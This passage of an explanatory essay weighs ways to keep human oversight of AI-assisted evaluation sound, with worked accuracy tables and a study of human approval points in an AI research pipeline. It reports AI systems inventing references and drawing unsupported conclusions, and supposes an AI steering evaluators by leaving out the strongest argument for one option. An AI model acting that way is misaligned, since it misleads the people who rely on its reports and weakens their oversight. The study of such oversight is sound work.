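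The main drawback is the time the reviewer needs to read each item without help. Her unaided judgement may also be unreliable. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that people struggle to reduce a long answer to one number, and cites a 2024 study in which graders changed their criteria while grading. The paper suggests that experts instead decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain and let an AI search for them. Humans would still choose the criteria, but someone would have to check whether the AI's search is accurate.

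### Arguments for both sides

According to IT之家, the farming trial's researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. The trial tested neither idea. Herdagdelen and colleagues worked with experts, but for them this remedy is still a proposal.

Recchia and colleagues tested two-sided arguments, though on freelancers, and found that the arguments helped on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. Reading both sides therefore probably led people to answer some questions wrongly that the model got right. That may be acceptable where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

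The method also takes extra reading time, and it can fail if the AI argues one side less well. For example, an AI that presents both options but leaves out the best reason for reporting a model's worst category still steers the evaluator toward reporting the average.

### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI might preserve the skills that reviewers need to overrule it. The colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors lost skill, with conflicting results, but neither tested whether such practice prevents the loss. It is a reasonable precaution for evaluators of AI, but its benefit has not been measured.

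Working without AI for half a day every two weeks would take up 5% of a reviewer's working time. Using real cases for this could also make decisions less accurate, since AI helps many people on average. Old cases with known answers avoid that problem, and the session can then double as the test of unaided competence that Ghanem recommends.

Banning AI may not keep it out of the sessions. 新智元 reports that in a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers in the group barred from using AI admitted to using it. The true share could be higher if some didn't admit it. A supervised session on a computer without AI access would prevent such use but would be impractical for thousands of volunteer reviewers working at home.

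### Separate appraisals, then a comparison

An institution can have a person and an AI assess the same item without seeing each other's answers, then send any disagreement to a second person. Suppose each person, including the one who settles disagreements, is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. The table compares this arrangement with two human reviewers, and with a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first and gives in to it half the times they would have disagreed.

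| Procedure for 1,000 items | Human readings | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, separately | 2,180 | 97.2% |
| One person and an AI, separately | 1,220 | 96.3% |
| One person who sees the AI's answer first | 1,110 | 90.7% |

Replacing one person with an AI reduces human readings by 44% and lowers accuracy by about one point. Showing the person the AI's answer first saves another 110 readings but lowers accuracy by more than five points, because half of the errors that would have caused a disagreement go unnoticed. The advantage would be smaller if the person and the AI tended to make errors on the same items.

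This remedy is the best tested on experts, since the London breast screening study found that it reduced the number of ordinary human readings without lowering final accuracy.

The benefit of combining human and AI ratings may depend on how much interpretation the task requires. Woelfle, Hirt and Janiaud (2024), in *Benchmarking Human–AI collaboration for common evidence appraisal tools*, found that it might reduce a second rater's workload when assessing how completely a study was reported or how rigorous its methods were. It did not reduce the workload for PRECIS-2, a more complex tool for judging how closely a trial resembles ordinary care. On their own, the study's language models did worse than people, but current models are much stronger.

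A more recent study of how well AI detects bias in medical trials found the same division. It concluded that AI is reliable on the objective parts of the assessment but limited on the interpretive ones, as quoted in HIFA's *Peer reviewers using AI to conduct instant 'peer review'* (2026). The study proposes that AI screen trials before experts evaluate them. This would save time, but if the experts can see the screening result, their judgements are no longer independent of the AI's, and their agreement with it is less informative.

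### Human decision points in an AI research pipeline

People can also keep control of a few important decisions and leave the rest to AI. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this in 280 runs of a system that carries out social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In the unrestricted version, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) handled every stage. In the restricted version, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

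The main experiment ran each version 100 times. Critical failures, such as an invented reference or an unsupported conclusion, occurred in 72% of the unrestricted runs and 16% of the restricted ones. The gap was largest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rates were 88% and 16%. The model had probably seen little about this dataset in training, so human control may help most on unfamiliar material. But four datasets are too few to establish that, and the two versions differed in their programs as well as their human decisions.

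Another 80 runs separated these two changes, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Who handled the data and statistics | Failures with human decisions | Failures without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| The language model | 45% | 70% |

Across both rows, human decisions reduced failures from 21 of 40 runs to 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. Fixed programs reduced failures from 23 of 40 runs to 11, a statistically significant difference. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for moving calculations from the language model to fixed programs than for adding human approval, although both probably help.

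The 16% figure also depends on how Zhu and colleagues counted. They recorded a success whenever the person refused to publish a flawed study, so a person who refused everything would have had no failures. Expert assessors found the method credible in 65% of restricted runs. At least 19 of the 100 runs therefore counted as successes despite an unconvincing method, presumably because the person stopped them. Stopping bad research is a benefit, but an institution would also want to know how many sound studies the person refused.

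Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent on these decisions or whether other people would have made the same ones. Each run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees. If the three decisions together took an expert an hour, her time would be by far the largest expense.
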